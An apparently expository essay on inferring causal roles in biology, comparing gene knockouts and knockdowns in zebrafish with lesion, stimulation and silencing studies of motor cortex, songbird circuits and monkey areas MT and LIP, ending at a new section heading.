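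Boone's feedback explanation doesn't quite fit either. In a feedback loop, the loss of a function leads to its recovery. Sober's imagined backup force works this way, switching on when gravity is absent. But emilins stay high in egfl7 mutants when researchers supply normal egfl7 mRNA, so the missing protein doesn't cause the increase. Measuring early, as Boone recommends, doesn't help much, because Actg2 rose within hours of the cut in a related gene's mRNA.

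Boone's broader point, that the other changes are effects of the intervention, still holds, but only if the model includes the mRNA. The truncating mutation changes both the protein and the mRNA's stability. It is a flawed intervention on the protein because it also affects vessels by a route that bypasses the protein, which violates the second condition for a clean intervention. Someone who left mRNA out of the model would see emilins rise with no apparent connection to Egfl7, and might well attribute this to a failure of modularity.

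Adding D to save modularity is defensible because it also led to new predictions. Blocking the destruction of mRNA should stop the compensation, and destroying normal mRNA should start it. Later experiments confirmed both predictions for several genes. If a philosopher could add a variable after any surprising result without such independent support, it is hard to see what could ever count against modularity.

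### Changing the resolution of the model

Strand and Oftedal (2013), in *Causation and counterfactual dependence in robust biological systems*, offer another way to count a gene as a cause even when removing it changes nothing. A causal claim is relative to a model, and researchers can choose how detailed the model is.

A coarser model combines the parts that can replace each other. In one species of roundworm, silencing either of two related genes alone has no detectable effect on egg production, but silencing both makes 97 per cent of the worms sterile. Egg production therefore depends on whether at least one of the two genes is working.

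For egfl7, the combined variable is the total E + M. Vessels depend on this total in all four fish, so the coarse model works for them, but it leaves out the difference between Egfl7 and emilins, which matters for other effects. *Epidermal growth factor-like domain 7 drives brain lymphatic endothelial cell development* describes fish with another truncating egfl7 mutation, whose blood vessels are normal but whose brain lymphatic cells fail to form their usual loops. If emilins rise in these fish as they do in the similar mutants, they can't replace Egfl7 in those cells.

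With a more detailed model, we can check the path one step at a time. For egfl7, the mutation removes nearly all of the protein, and removing 80 per cent of it with a morpholino damages vessels. Each step makes a difference, so egfl7 is a cause of normal vessels even though the truncating mutation leaves them normal. Strand and Oftedal add that the first step must produce a change that matters to the second, as it does here.

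The stepwise approach seems better for egfl7 because it explains why the knockdown is informative. The knockdown tests the second step in a fish whose emilin levels are still normal. But the approach needs an experiment that changes the protein without triggering compensation, and for many genes nobody has done one.

Without that experiment, it is easy to report one comparison as the whole answer. A recent review, *Zebrafish model for studying vascular development and vascular-related disease*, cites knockdown results and concludes that EGFL7 is indispensable for maintaining the structure of blood vessels. This reasonably describes fish with normal amounts of emilin, but fish with the truncating mutation live to breed without EGFL7.

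## Motor cortex: removal, stimulation and temporary silencing

In the egfl7 fish, a sudden partial loss did more harm than a permanent and nearly complete one. Neuroscientists have a similar puzzle with motor cortex, an area in the brain's outer layer that sends signals to the spinal cord and to deeper areas that control movement. Rats can still make a movement they learned before losing motor cortex, but briefly silencing the area disrupts the same movement. The oldest evidence about motor cortex comes from a third method, electrical stimulation.

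### Stimulating a dog's cortex

*A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation* describes how, in 1870, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig removed the top of a dog's skull and applied brief pulses from a battery through platinum wires. Pulses to the front part of the cortex made muscles contract, and pulses to different spots moved different parts of the body. Until then, physiologists had generally believed that electricity could not excite the brain.

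Fritsch and Hitzig concluded from this that individual mental functions, "probably all", depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex, as translated in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a signal starting at a particular spot can reach particular muscles. It doesn't show that a dog uses that spot when it walks.

The Strasbourg physiologist Friedrich Goltz didn't accept even the narrower claim. According to *Goltz against cerebral localization* (Gamboa, 2020), he rejected all evidence from stimulation because nobody could tell how far the current spread through the tissue. Other physiologists shared this worry but responded by combining stimulation with removal, including the Scottish neurologist David Ferrier, who had used stimulation to produce movements in a wide range of mammals.

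### Goltz's dog and Ferrier's monkeys

*Recent Results of Experiments upon the Brains of Animals*, a reprint of The Lancet's report, describes the talks in which Goltz and Ferrier presented their results at the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Goltz had removed brain tissue from dogs, first by washing it out with a jet of water and later with rotating drills. He said that a dog could lose most of the grey matter of both hemispheres, including the supposed motor areas, and live for a long time without any definite paralysis. Its senses were dull and its movements clumsy.

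Ferrier replied that a dog might need only the basal ganglia, groups of neurons deep in the brain, to do what Goltz described. He also warned against generalizing from one species. He and Gerald Yeo had made small lesions in monkeys with an electrically heated instrument, used antiseptics to prevent inflammation, and watched the animals for months.

Goltz and Ferrier had both brought animals. Apart from some clumsiness, Goltz's dog seemed close to normal, though it showed no fear when someone cracked a whip and ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023, *A robust role for motor cortex*). One of Ferrier's monkeys had lost its left motor area in mid-January. Its face had recovered within a fortnight, but almost seven months later its right leg was still partly paralysed and it had never regained the use of its right arm. A second monkey, with lesions in the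 supposed hearing areas, did not react when someone set off percussion caps near its head. The two monkeys' opposite deficits come close to what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation.

The experimenters then killed the dog and the paralysed monkey under anaesthetic and gave the brains to a committee. According to *The Goltz-Ferrier debates and the triumph of cerebral localizationalist theory*, the committee confirmed that Ferrier's lesion was where he had said it would be, as onlookers could already see, and that Goltz's dog had kept considerable portions of its cortex, including parts that Ferrier considered motor centres. The episode did a great deal to establish Ferrier's view.

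However, the first published pictures of the dog's brain were unreliable. Langley (1883) complained in *Report on the parts destroyed on the right side of the brain* that the woodcuts had gone to print without the committee seeing them, and that one showed a thick mass of connective tissue as uninjured cortex. This made Goltz's removal look smaller at that spot than it was.

Because the removal was incomplete, this dog was not a counterexample to Ferrier. It didn't show that dogs need motor cortex to move either, and later evidence from dogs favoured Goltz. Goltz later removed both hemispheres completely and kept one dog alive for 18 months after the operation. Charles Sherrington studied some of Goltz's dogs after the corticospinal tract, the bundle of fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord, had degenerated almost completely on both sides. They could still run, leap and turn, and he noticed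 only clumsiness in fine movements.

Ferrier and Goltz were therefore each largely right about their own species, just as two laboratories can correctly report different effects of deleting the same gene in different strains of mice. Lopes and colleagues point to an anatomical difference that may explain why the species differ. In monkeys and humans, some corticospinal fibres connect directly to the neurons that drive the muscles. In cats and rats, the fibres mostly end on other cells in the spinal cord, and movement commands from the cortex probably reach the muscles indirectly.

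### Permanent and temporary losses

Goltz also made a general argument against experiments like Ferrier's. An operation might disturb or inhibit areas that the wound never touched, so an ability could disappear even if the removed tissue had nothing to do with it. He therefore counted a loss as evidence about function only if it was permanent and occurred in every case. He had learned this caution from his own mistakes, having reported in 1876 that dogs with damage to both hemispheres permanently lost the ability to hold objects with their front paws, then found in 1879 that they regained it if he waited longer.

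He trusted preserved abilities much more. He thought that if a single animal could still move all its muscles at will after losing most of the motor zone, the theory that the zone controls movement was false.

Ferrier could answer part of this objection because his monkeys' paralysis had lasted for months. Ferrier and Yeo's *A record of Experiments on the Effects of Lesion of Different Regions* (1884) also presented their results together so that readers could compare lesions in different places under similar conditions. If shock or inflammation from surgery caused the paralysis, a similar lesion elsewhere should cause it too. This comparison works like a sham operation, but it doesn't rule out a disturbance that travels from motor cortex to the particular areas it supplies.

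Hitzig and another localiser, Hermann Munk, refused to ignore temporary losses. Localisers could explain recovery by supposing that other areas took over the lost function, but Goltz thought this explanation unwittingly gave up localisation. If another area can take over a function, it isn't obvious what it means to say that the function belongs to the first.

Goltz's rule would also miss any function that two areas can each support. *Methods matter*, a review of techniques for interfering with the brain, gives the example of rapid eye movements in monkeys. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump, and both areas connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. Permanently removing one area causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. By Goltz's rule, neither area would count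 as controlling eye movements. Similarly, deleting only one of two interchangeable genes does not affect growth.

### What each method compares

Let R be the state of the region and B the state of the rest of the brain, and let B* be the rest of the brain after it has adjusted to losing the region. Each method measures the difference between normal behaviour, Y(R normal, B), and behaviour in a different state.

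| Method | State compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | Y(R driven by a current, B) |
| Temporary silencing | Y(R silent, B) |
| Lesion, tested soon after | Y(R destroyed, B disturbed by surgery) |
| Lesion, tested weeks later | Y(R destroyed, B*) |

Stimulation adds an abnormal signal to an intact brain, so it can't show whether the animal normally relies on the region. The same limit applies to microstimulation of visual areas. Temporary silencing also leaves the brain intact, but the rest of the brain suddenly has to work without input it normally receives.

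A subject tested long after a lesion differs from an intact one both in lacking the region and in whatever has adjusted since. This can make the region look less important than it was. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on hearing, reports that performance often keeps changing for a long time after auditory cortex is lost, and that the worst deficits tend to come early.

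### A learned movement that survives removal

Earlier studies had mixed together dexterity, such as moving individual fingers, and the ability to carry out a learned sequence. Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) wanted to separate the two in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward. Pressing a lever takes little dexterity, but each rat worked out its own sequence of paw movements to fill the gap and repeated it very precisely.

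The researchers then destroyed motor cortex on the side opposite the paw, and later on the other side. Before the lesions, the rats had a ten-day break from the task, which gives a baseline for the effect of time away. According to slides from a 2015 talk by Ölveczky, the senior researcher, the lesions had a significant effect in only 1 of 11 rats. Each of the others produced its own old movement pattern on the first day back.

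When the researchers destroyed motor cortex before training, however, the rats never learned the precise sequences. Kawai and colleagues infer that motor cortex trains deeper circuits to produce the movement without it. Whether motor cortex makes a difference to the skill therefore depends on whether the rat loses the cortex before or after learning.

In the Harvard Gazette article *Creatures of habit* (2015), Ölveczky said that many researchers, including himself, had wrongly generalised from studies of fine motor skills, which motor cortex lesions often severely impair.

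### The same movement under silencing

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained five rats on the same task, then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the part of motor cortex that controls the forelimb, on the side opposite the preferred paw. A trial counted as successful if the gap between presses was within 20 per cent of the target (560 to 840 milliseconds). The rats' success rate dropped sharply and their paw movements became disordered. After larger doses, two rats made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

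The muscimol probably reached much less tissue than Kawai's lesions destroyed, judging by how far a dye spread from the same volume of fluid. So silencing a small part of motor cortex did more harm than removing a much larger part. The most direct comparison comes from one rat that performed badly on the lowest dose of muscimol. When the researchers later destroyed its motor cortex and tested it ten days afterwards, it performed as well as before.

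Activating motor cortex also disrupted the sequence. In another five rats, Otchy and colleagues made neurons in motor cortex respond to light. Flashes lasting 50 milliseconds or one second produced no visible movement in a resting rat, but they disrupted the sequence if they began at the first lever press.

### Why silencing ruined a finch's song

The team couldn't follow the downstream effects in the rats because nobody had mapped the circuits behind the lever skill well enough. The circuit behind the male zebra finch's learned courtship song is much better known. An area called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a smaller area called Nif sends HVC signals that excite its neurons.

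The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which started singing again two days later with close to normal songs. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five other birds, those birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds and of adults without HVC. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect in another five birds, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

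Otchy and colleagues then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side in 11 birds. In four of them the lesion destroyed more than 80 per cent of Nif, and these gave the following timetable:

- HVC's activity between songs fell immediately and recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, about 95 per cent of it was complete after 10 hours.
- The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded.
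- By the second day the song was reliably back to normal.
- By the third day HVC's activity during song differed from its old pattern no more than normal drift in the recordings would explain.

The more of Nif a lesion destroyed, the more it changed HVC's activity during song (correlation of about 0.9 in magnitude), so the loss of Nif explains the change better than general damage from the current does.

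The researchers attribute the recovery to homeostasis, in which neurons that become too quiet adjust until they fire at their usual rate again. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an HVC neuron fires when its input reaches 12 units, and it gets 10 from other HVC neurons and 5 from Nif. Without Nif it gets only 10 and stays silent, which breaks the chain of neurons that produces the song. If its threshold then drifts down to 9, it fires again without Nif. Otchy and colleagues simulated such a chain, and lowering the threshold restored its activity.

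In this model, Nif supplies drive to HVC, which already contains the information about what to sing. HVC depends on Nif in a normal bird, so "off-target" is a slightly misleading name for the effect of silencing Nif. But it would be a mistake to infer that the information about what to sing comes from Nif.

### Telling the two readings apart

The other reading is that the silenced region does supply information, and after a lesion the brain finds another way to produce the behaviour. Silencing would then reveal the region's normal role, which a test long after the lesion would miss. Both readings predict a deficit under silencing and none after recovery from a lesion, so researchers need other observations to choose between them.

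| Observation | Silencing disturbs downstream areas | The brain finds a new route |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery without practice | expected | less likely, because the animal has no chance to relearn |
| Form of the recovered behaviour | the animal's own old pattern | may differ from the old pattern |
| Activity in downstream areas | returns to its old pattern | may settle into a new one |
| Removing another area after recovery | hurts only if the behaviour always needed that area | brings the deficit back if that area has taken over |
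| Constant, uninformative input during silencing | may restore the behaviour | does not restore it |

The finches fit the first reading on the first three counts, and the rats on the first two. Otchy and colleagues chose these skills because they could prevent practice. A rat will walk after a lesion, but it can't practise a lever sequence without the lever. The results are therefore good evidence against relearning, but weaker evidence against a route that already existed and needed no practice to take over.

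The fourth test goes back to Sherrington. He and Albert Grünbaum removed the arm or leg area of motor cortex in apes, and the paralysis disappeared in about five weeks, according to a summary in *Progress in Neurology* (1902). In later experiments that Lopes and colleagues describe, Sherrington's group stimulated the cortex next to the lesion and the motor cortex on the other side, and neither moved the recovered limb. Removing those areas caused no new deficit, so neither area had taken over control of the limb. Some decades later, Glees and Cole made smaller lesions in the thumb and finger areas of monkeys, but in their experiments stimulating the surrounding cortex moved the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back.

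Both results could be right. After a small lesion, nearby cortex still has working connections to the spinal cord and can take over, but removing the whole arm area probably destroys those connections too. So recovery by a new route does happen, at least in monkeys, but it has to be tested for in each case.

The fifth test would be the most direct, because it would restore the drive Nif provides but not the information it carries. It would also be hard, because the experimenter would have to supply the missing input without causing a new disturbance.

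### Newer tests

Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, tested two inputs to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, in rats trained on precise movement patterns. One input comes from motor cortex and the other from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum prevented rats from learning the skill but had no effect once they had learned it. Silencing the thalamic neurons that project there disrupted the learned skill, and the rats could not relearn it.

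This supports Kawai's idea that deeper circuits hold the skill after training. It doesn't fully explain the muscimol result, because motor cortex also projects to the brainstem, the spinal cord and other areas, and the disturbance could travel along any of these projections.

A 2025 experiment reported in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* used light to disturb the endings of Nif's fibres inside HVC for 200 milliseconds during song. The light changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but the experiment found no significant change in the accuracy of the song or in two other measures of its sound in four singing birds. That is what one would expect if HVC doesn't need moment-to-moment instructions from Nif. But four birds is a small sample, and the light may have affected HVC less during song than under anaesthesia.

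Recovery can also take much longer than it did after the Nif lesions. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes adult songbirds in which researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons, which normally restrain other neurons. The song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days before becoming very similar to the original again. A researcher who tested these birds after ten days would have called the deficit lasting, while one who tested them after four months might have seen nothing wrong. Some of HVC's activity stayed abnormal, so an animal can recover its old behaviour without its brain returning to its old state.

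In mice that practise a forelimb movement for months, silencing the primary motor cortex disrupts the movement early in training but not late. A deficit could come from the loss of information from the motor cortex or from a disturbance that silencing causes downstream. When there is no deficit, any such disturbance must have been too small to matter for that movement, so a null result like this is more informative than a deficit.

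*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* argues against extending Kawai's conclusion to all learned skills. Briefly silencing the cortex stopped mice from starting or completing a reach for a food pellet, including the parts of the movement that need no dexterity. The proposed explanation is that the mice had to learn where the target was, while Kawai's rats only had to learn an interval. The one rat that got worse after Kawai's lesions was also the one that made precise movements to the lever, but one rat is weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between lesions and brief silencing may also matter.

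The choice of task makes it hard to say which skills need motor cortex. Mizes (2024) recommends building tasks for rats from movements that deeper areas can already generate. If a rat fails after a lesion, the researcher can attribute the failure to loss of the learned sequence, because the rat can still make the individual movements.

Lopes and colleagues looked for something that rats without motor cortex can't do even after a long recovery. They destroyed the forelimb motor cortex in 11 rats, waited four weeks, and compared them with 11 controls on an obstacle course that the rats crossed in the dark for water. After four training sessions, rats with lesions took an average of 4.4 seconds to cross, and controls took 4.6. The lesions varied greatly in size, and six were small. But a separate group of rats with much larger removals of cortex also learned to cross as fast as the controls,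 though their hind paws slipped a lot at first.

The researchers could loosen a step so that it gave way under the rat's weight. Rats with lesions performed normally over repeated trials but were clearly impaired when a step collapsed unexpectedly. Lopes and colleagues propose that motor cortex helps an animal respond quickly to unexpected events. Earlier work on cats supports this proposal, since the effects of damage to the corticospinal tract were clearest the first time a cat met a new obstacle. Kawai's rats had pressed the same lever thousands of times, so the task gave them little chance to show this deficit.

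## Motion judgements in monkeys: evidence from areas MT and LIP

In the rats and finches, silencing an area and removing it had different effects. In research on how monkeys judge motion, neuroscientists have used both of these methods, as well as recording and stimulation, on much the same task, so all four can be compared. They have concentrated on two areas of the cortex, the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps to link vision to eye movements. The methods gave consistent results for MT. For LIP, recording and stimulation suggested that the area helps the monkey decide, but silencing it in a later experiment had almost no effect on the monkey's decisions.

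### Judging the direction of noisy dots

The monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while dots flicker in a circular patch elsewhere on the screen. The experimenter moves a percentage of the dots, called the coherence, in one direction and replots the rest at random. The direction is obvious at 100 per cent coherence, and there is none to see at 0. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two targets and gets a drink if it is right. In the early experiments, the monkey's threshold was the coherence at which it was right 82 per cent of the time.

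The effect of a drug or a current on such choices can take two forms, which a standard equation keeps apart:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s)).

Here p is the probability of choosing a particular target, and s is the coherence, positive if the dots move towards that target and negative if they move away. A monkey with a lower β₁ is less sensitive to motion. A monkey with β₀ below zero is biased against the target. If β₀ is −0.5, for example, it chooses that target on 38 per cent of the trials in which the dots have no overall direction.

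### MT: lesions, recording and stimulation agree

MT contains a map of the visual field, and more than 90 per cent of its neurons prefer motion in a particular direction. Newsome and Pare (1988), in *A selective impairment of motion perception following lesions*, destroyed small parts of the area with chemical injections. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, report that each injection of 1 to 4 microlitres of ibotenic acid, which kills neurons, usually destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex.

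The next day, thresholds in the matching part of the visual field were three to eight times as high as before, so a monkey that had needed 6 per cent coherence would have needed between 18 and 48 per cent. Thresholds on the other side of the visual field stayed the same, so the monkey had not lost interest in the task. It also judged the orientation of faint, stationary stripes as well as before.

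With daily practice, the monkey was back to its old thresholds within a week. In another monkey, several injections destroyed the whole of MT on one side. Its thresholds improved after the first week but never returned to normal. Some of its recovery must therefore have come from outside MT, while the quick and complete recovery from the small lesion probably depended partly on the remaining MT tissue. Anyone who had tested only the small lesion, and only after a week, would have concluded that the task didn't depend on MT.

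The lesions don't show what MT contributes, because MT might merely keep another area excited, as Nif seems to do for HVC in the finch. Newsome and colleagues considered this possibility and began by checking whether MT neurons carry enough information to explain the monkey's performance.

They imagined an observer who sees only how often one neuron and a twin that prefers the opposite direction fire on each trial. The observer picks the direction preferred by whichever neuron fired more. For the twin's responses, they used the same neuron's responses to motion in the opposite direction. For one neuron, the observer's threshold was 4.4 per cent coherence and the monkey's on the same trials was 6.1 per cent. The two thresholds were within a factor of two of each other for 76 per cent of the 60 neurons.

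The information is therefore in MT, but the monkey might not use it. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) tested whether it does by stimulating MT while the monkey watched the dots. Neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. A current of 10 microamperes, at 200 pulses per second, directly activates neurons within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode tip, which is roughly the scale of a column.

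The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of the 30 it shifted them towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The effect was equivalent to adding 7.7 per cent coherence to the dots at one site and 20.1 per cent at another. Neurons at two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them shifted the choices in opposite directions.

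This makes it very unlikely that MT supplies only general excitation, which wouldn't favour a particular column's preferred direction. The case for MT in this task is strong because each method makes up for a weakness in the others. But it doesn't extend to all motion perception, because Newsome and colleagues deliberately chose dots that drive MT neurons strongly and other neurons weakly.

### LIP: activity that looks like a decision

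MT neurons respond to the motion as it arrives. To make a choice, the monkey also has to combine the motion over time and turn the result into an eye movement. LIP seemed a good place to look for this step, because many of its neurons fire when something appears in a particular part of the visual field, called the neuron's response field, or when the monkey intends to look there. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, described initial recordings from LIP during the dot task.

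In these experiments, one of the two targets is in the neuron's response field and the dots are outside it. The neuron's firing rises if the motion favours that target and falls if it favours the other, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. Just before the eye movement, firing reaches about the same level whatever the strength of the motion, as one would expect if LIP adds up evidence until there is enough to act on.

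Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006), in *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, tested whether this activity affects the decision. They stimulated 24 sites in two monkeys with 10 to 20 microamperes while the dots were on the screen, and let the monkeys answer whenever they were ready. The table gives each effect as the extra coherence that would have produced it.

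| Effect of stimulating LIP | Monkey B | Monkey S |
|---|---|---|
| More choices of the target in the response field | 2.1 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| Faster choices of that target | 4.3 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Slower choices of the other target | 7.7 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

The current never triggered an eye movement by itself. When the monkeys only had to look at a single target, with no decision to make, the current changed their reaction time by less than 2 milliseconds out of about 220. So it probably didn't act on the movement itself.

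Stimulating LIP affects choices much less than stimulating MT. At sites with similar effects on reaction time, stimulation shifted choices by an average of 11.1 per cent coherence in MT and 1.6 per cent in LIP. Hanks and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which a noisy running total of evidence starts at 0 and drifts at a rate μ = kC, where C is the coherence and k is a constant. The monkey chooses one target if the total reaches +A and the other if it reaches −A.

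For monkey B, the model fits best if stimulating MT is like adding 9.3 per cent to C, and stimulating LIP is like adding 16.9 per cent of A to the total. MT stimulation adds evidence throughout the trial, while LIP stimulation gives one target a fixed head start. With no motion in the dots, the chance of reaching +A first from a starting point x is (A + x)/2A, so the head start raises this chance only from 50 to about 58 per cent. But the head start also shortens the decision by about 12 per cent when the monkey chooses that target and lengthens it by about 10 per cent when the monkey chooses the other.

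The fit is elegant and puts LIP at a later stage than MT. But it doesn't show that a monkey needs LIP to decide, for the same reason that Fritsch and Hitzig's electrical stimulation didn't show that a dog needs its motor cortex to walk.

### Silencing both areas

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP and then silenced each area with muscimol in the same two monkeys. Instead of the usual dots, the monkeys watched a display that moved in seven pulses and judged its overall direction. The drug silenced neurons within an estimated 2.5 millimetres of the injection, and recordings a millimetre away confirmed that neurons there had stopped firing.

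They also measured choice probability, which is how well an observer could guess the monkey's choice from a neuron's firing across trials with the same motion on the screen. A value of 0.5 means the guesses are no better than chance.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Silencing sessions | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5 per cent | 3.7 per cent (not significant) |

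The monkeys could do the task without LIP, even though its neurons best predicted their choices. Silencing LIP didn't bias those choices either. The monkeys also gave early and late motion about the same weight as before, so they hadn't kept up their scores by combining the evidence differently.

The drug did affect another task, in which two targets appeared briefly and the monkey later looked at the remembered position of whichever one it chose. After the injection, the monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9 per cent less often on average. In one session the share of such choices fell from 56 to 31 per cent. Eye movements to that side also landed about a third of a degree further from the target. These effects rule out the simplest explanation for the null result, that the drug hadn't worked.

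Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation, but found no sign that performance changed during a session or over successive sessions. In six further sessions they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP serves, so that the LIP in the other hemisphere would be of little use, and silencing still had no clear effect. They suggest that LIP's decision signals may come back to it from other areas, or may develop because of the monkeys' extensive training. As for Hanks's result, they point out that a current can activate connected areas as well as the one under the electrode.

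This is a strong argument against treating LIP as the place where the monkey makes the decision, but a weaker argument that LIP has no part in it, since Katz and colleagues allow that other areas may do the same work in parallel.

### Where to look and what one is looking at

Katz and colleagues had put a target, not the moving display, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons serve. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, objected that this tested only the motor side of a decision, where to move, and not how the monkey evaluates what it sees. They concluded from their own silencing experiments that the area does have a causal role. Freedman, the senior researcher, says in the University of Chicago's *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images* that researchers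 had traditionally linked this part of the brain to spatial attention and planning actions, and had focused less on its role in processing images.

LIP may therefore matter more for interpreting a stimulus than for choosing a target. If so, experiments that put the target in the silenced field would miss most of LIP's contribution. Other groups were looking for a bias in target choice, but that bias was tiny in Zhou and Freedman's monkeys.

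How the monkey responds may also matter. Kubanek and colleagues found that silencing LIP biased the choices monkeys made with their eyes but not those they made with a hand. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports partly conflicting results and attributes the conflict to the tasks. Kubanek's monkeys had to judge which of two targets had appeared first, while the monkeys in the other study could choose freely between equally rewarded targets.

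### A deficit that lasts a few hundred trials

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that Katz's experiment had silenced too little of LIP and that averaging over a whole session had hidden a temporary effect. They first mapped the neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, then aimed to silence as many of them as possible in one hemisphere. They estimate that they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz's group or Zhou and Freedman did.

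Two monkeys did the dot task, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three of the four received muscimol, typically 160 micrograms per session (20 microlitres at 8 micrograms per microlitre). In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to give LIP neurons an artificial receptor, which let them silence the neurons by injecting the drug clozapine under the skin.

All four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced LIP less often than before the drug, in the first 100 trials of the first muscimol session or, for the fourth monkey, after a high dose of clozapine. In the sessions with a clear early bias, they were right on only about 60 per cent of the trials in which that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100 per cent when the other target was correct. The bias faded, and in most sessions had nearly gone by trial 500.

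The researchers checked that the neurons were still silent. At the end of the session, an experimenter also held out two pieces of fruit to two of the monkeys, one on each side. Both monkeys strongly preferred the piece on the side of the silenced LIP. Their recovery was limited to the task they had just been doing, which suggests that practice matters more than time. The bias was still there when they started the task, even though the infusion alone had taken about 50 minutes, during which they watched cartoons. Practice seems to matter less for the finches, which recovered their songs without it.

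The bias also shrank from one session to the next in all three monkeys that received muscimol. In the fourth monkey, the bias depended strongly on the clozapine dose, and the researchers found no trend across sessions.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The first monkey received 45 microlitres in its first session and usually 20 after that, so the smaller dose could explain part of its improvement. The analysis of fading within sessions includes only sessions with a significant bias in the first 100 trials. If chance had exaggerated some of those early biases, they would have shrunk later. But chance wouldn't explain a gradual decline over several hundred trials, which was highly significant in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

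Averaging can hide an effect like this. Suppose silencing lowers a monkey's accuracy by 20 percentage points at the start, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. The average loss over a session of 1,000 trials is then only 5 points. Averaging is a plausible part of the explanation for Katz's result, but not all of it, because Katz and colleagues looked for a change during sessions and found none. The smaller silenced region may have left enough working LIP tissue for the monkeys to compensate almost immediately. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in Katz's display may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time. But Katz's group also found no disruption in a control experiment with the older moving-dot display.

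### "LIP is for decisions" under each comparison

The two silencing experiments look less contradictory once each result has its comparison attached.

| Comparison | What the claim would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same monkey with its brain intact, over whole sessions | Monkeys judge motion worse without one LIP | No detectable loss (Katz) |
| The side served by the silenced LIP against the side served by the untouched one | Losing one LIP tilts choices towards the other side | Yes, early in a session (Jeurissen) |
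| The first 100 trials against the last 100 before the drug | The monkey was relying on LIP until then | A bias in all four monkeys (Jeurissen) |
| Several hundred trials later, with LIP still silent | The monkey can't choose normally without that LIP | No, the bias has nearly gone (Jeurissen) |

The early trials are the best guide to what LIP does in a normal monkey, but a deficit in those trials could come from a disturbance in other areas that depend on LIP, as Otchy's experiments showed. Jeurissen and colleagues accept this and add that a null result doesn't show that the silenced tissue has no causal role.

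Activating LIP neurons makes a monkey choose their target more often, and silencing them makes it choose that target less often, so it is reasonable to conclude that activity in LIP influences which target the monkey picks. It doesn't follow that LIP adds up the evidence about motion, because a monkey that was paying less attention to one side of space would show the same bias. Jeurissen and colleagues compare this bias to a change in how likely or valuable a target seems. They found no consistent loss of sensitivity, though they argue that we shouldn't expect one while the LIP in the other hemisphere is still working.

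Choice probability is a poor guide to how much an area matters. An LIP neuron that only received a signal of the decision from elsewhere would predict the choice very well, while an MT neuron that helps to cause the choice may predict it only weakly, because the monkey draws on many such neurons at once. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities by measuring choice probability before and after silencing nearby neurons, using slow electrical signals from groups of cells in MT and another visual area, V4. It concludes that decision signals from different sources appear at different frequencies.

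Recent work on LIP mostly examines how it fits into a larger circuit. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps move the eyes, raised the average firing rate of LIP neurons just before the end of a decision from 20.6 to 26.4. It was as if the monkey needed a stronger signal from LIP before committing to a choice. This suggests that the mechanism that ends the decision is downstream of LIP, and the rise is easier to explain if LIP normally sends input to that mechanism than if LIP only receives a signal about the outcome.

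In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), monkeys made one eye movement to show that they had decided and a later one to show what they had decided, so researchers could look for the two signals separately in LIP. The recordings can't show whether the monkeys needed LIP for either step.

A more direct test would silence as much of LIP as Jeurissen did, with both targets on the side it serves. If LIP adds up the evidence, this should make the monkey less sensitive to motion in the first 100 trials. Katz found no clear effect in six sessions with that target arrangement, but silenced a smaller region.

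## A microprocessor with single transistors removed

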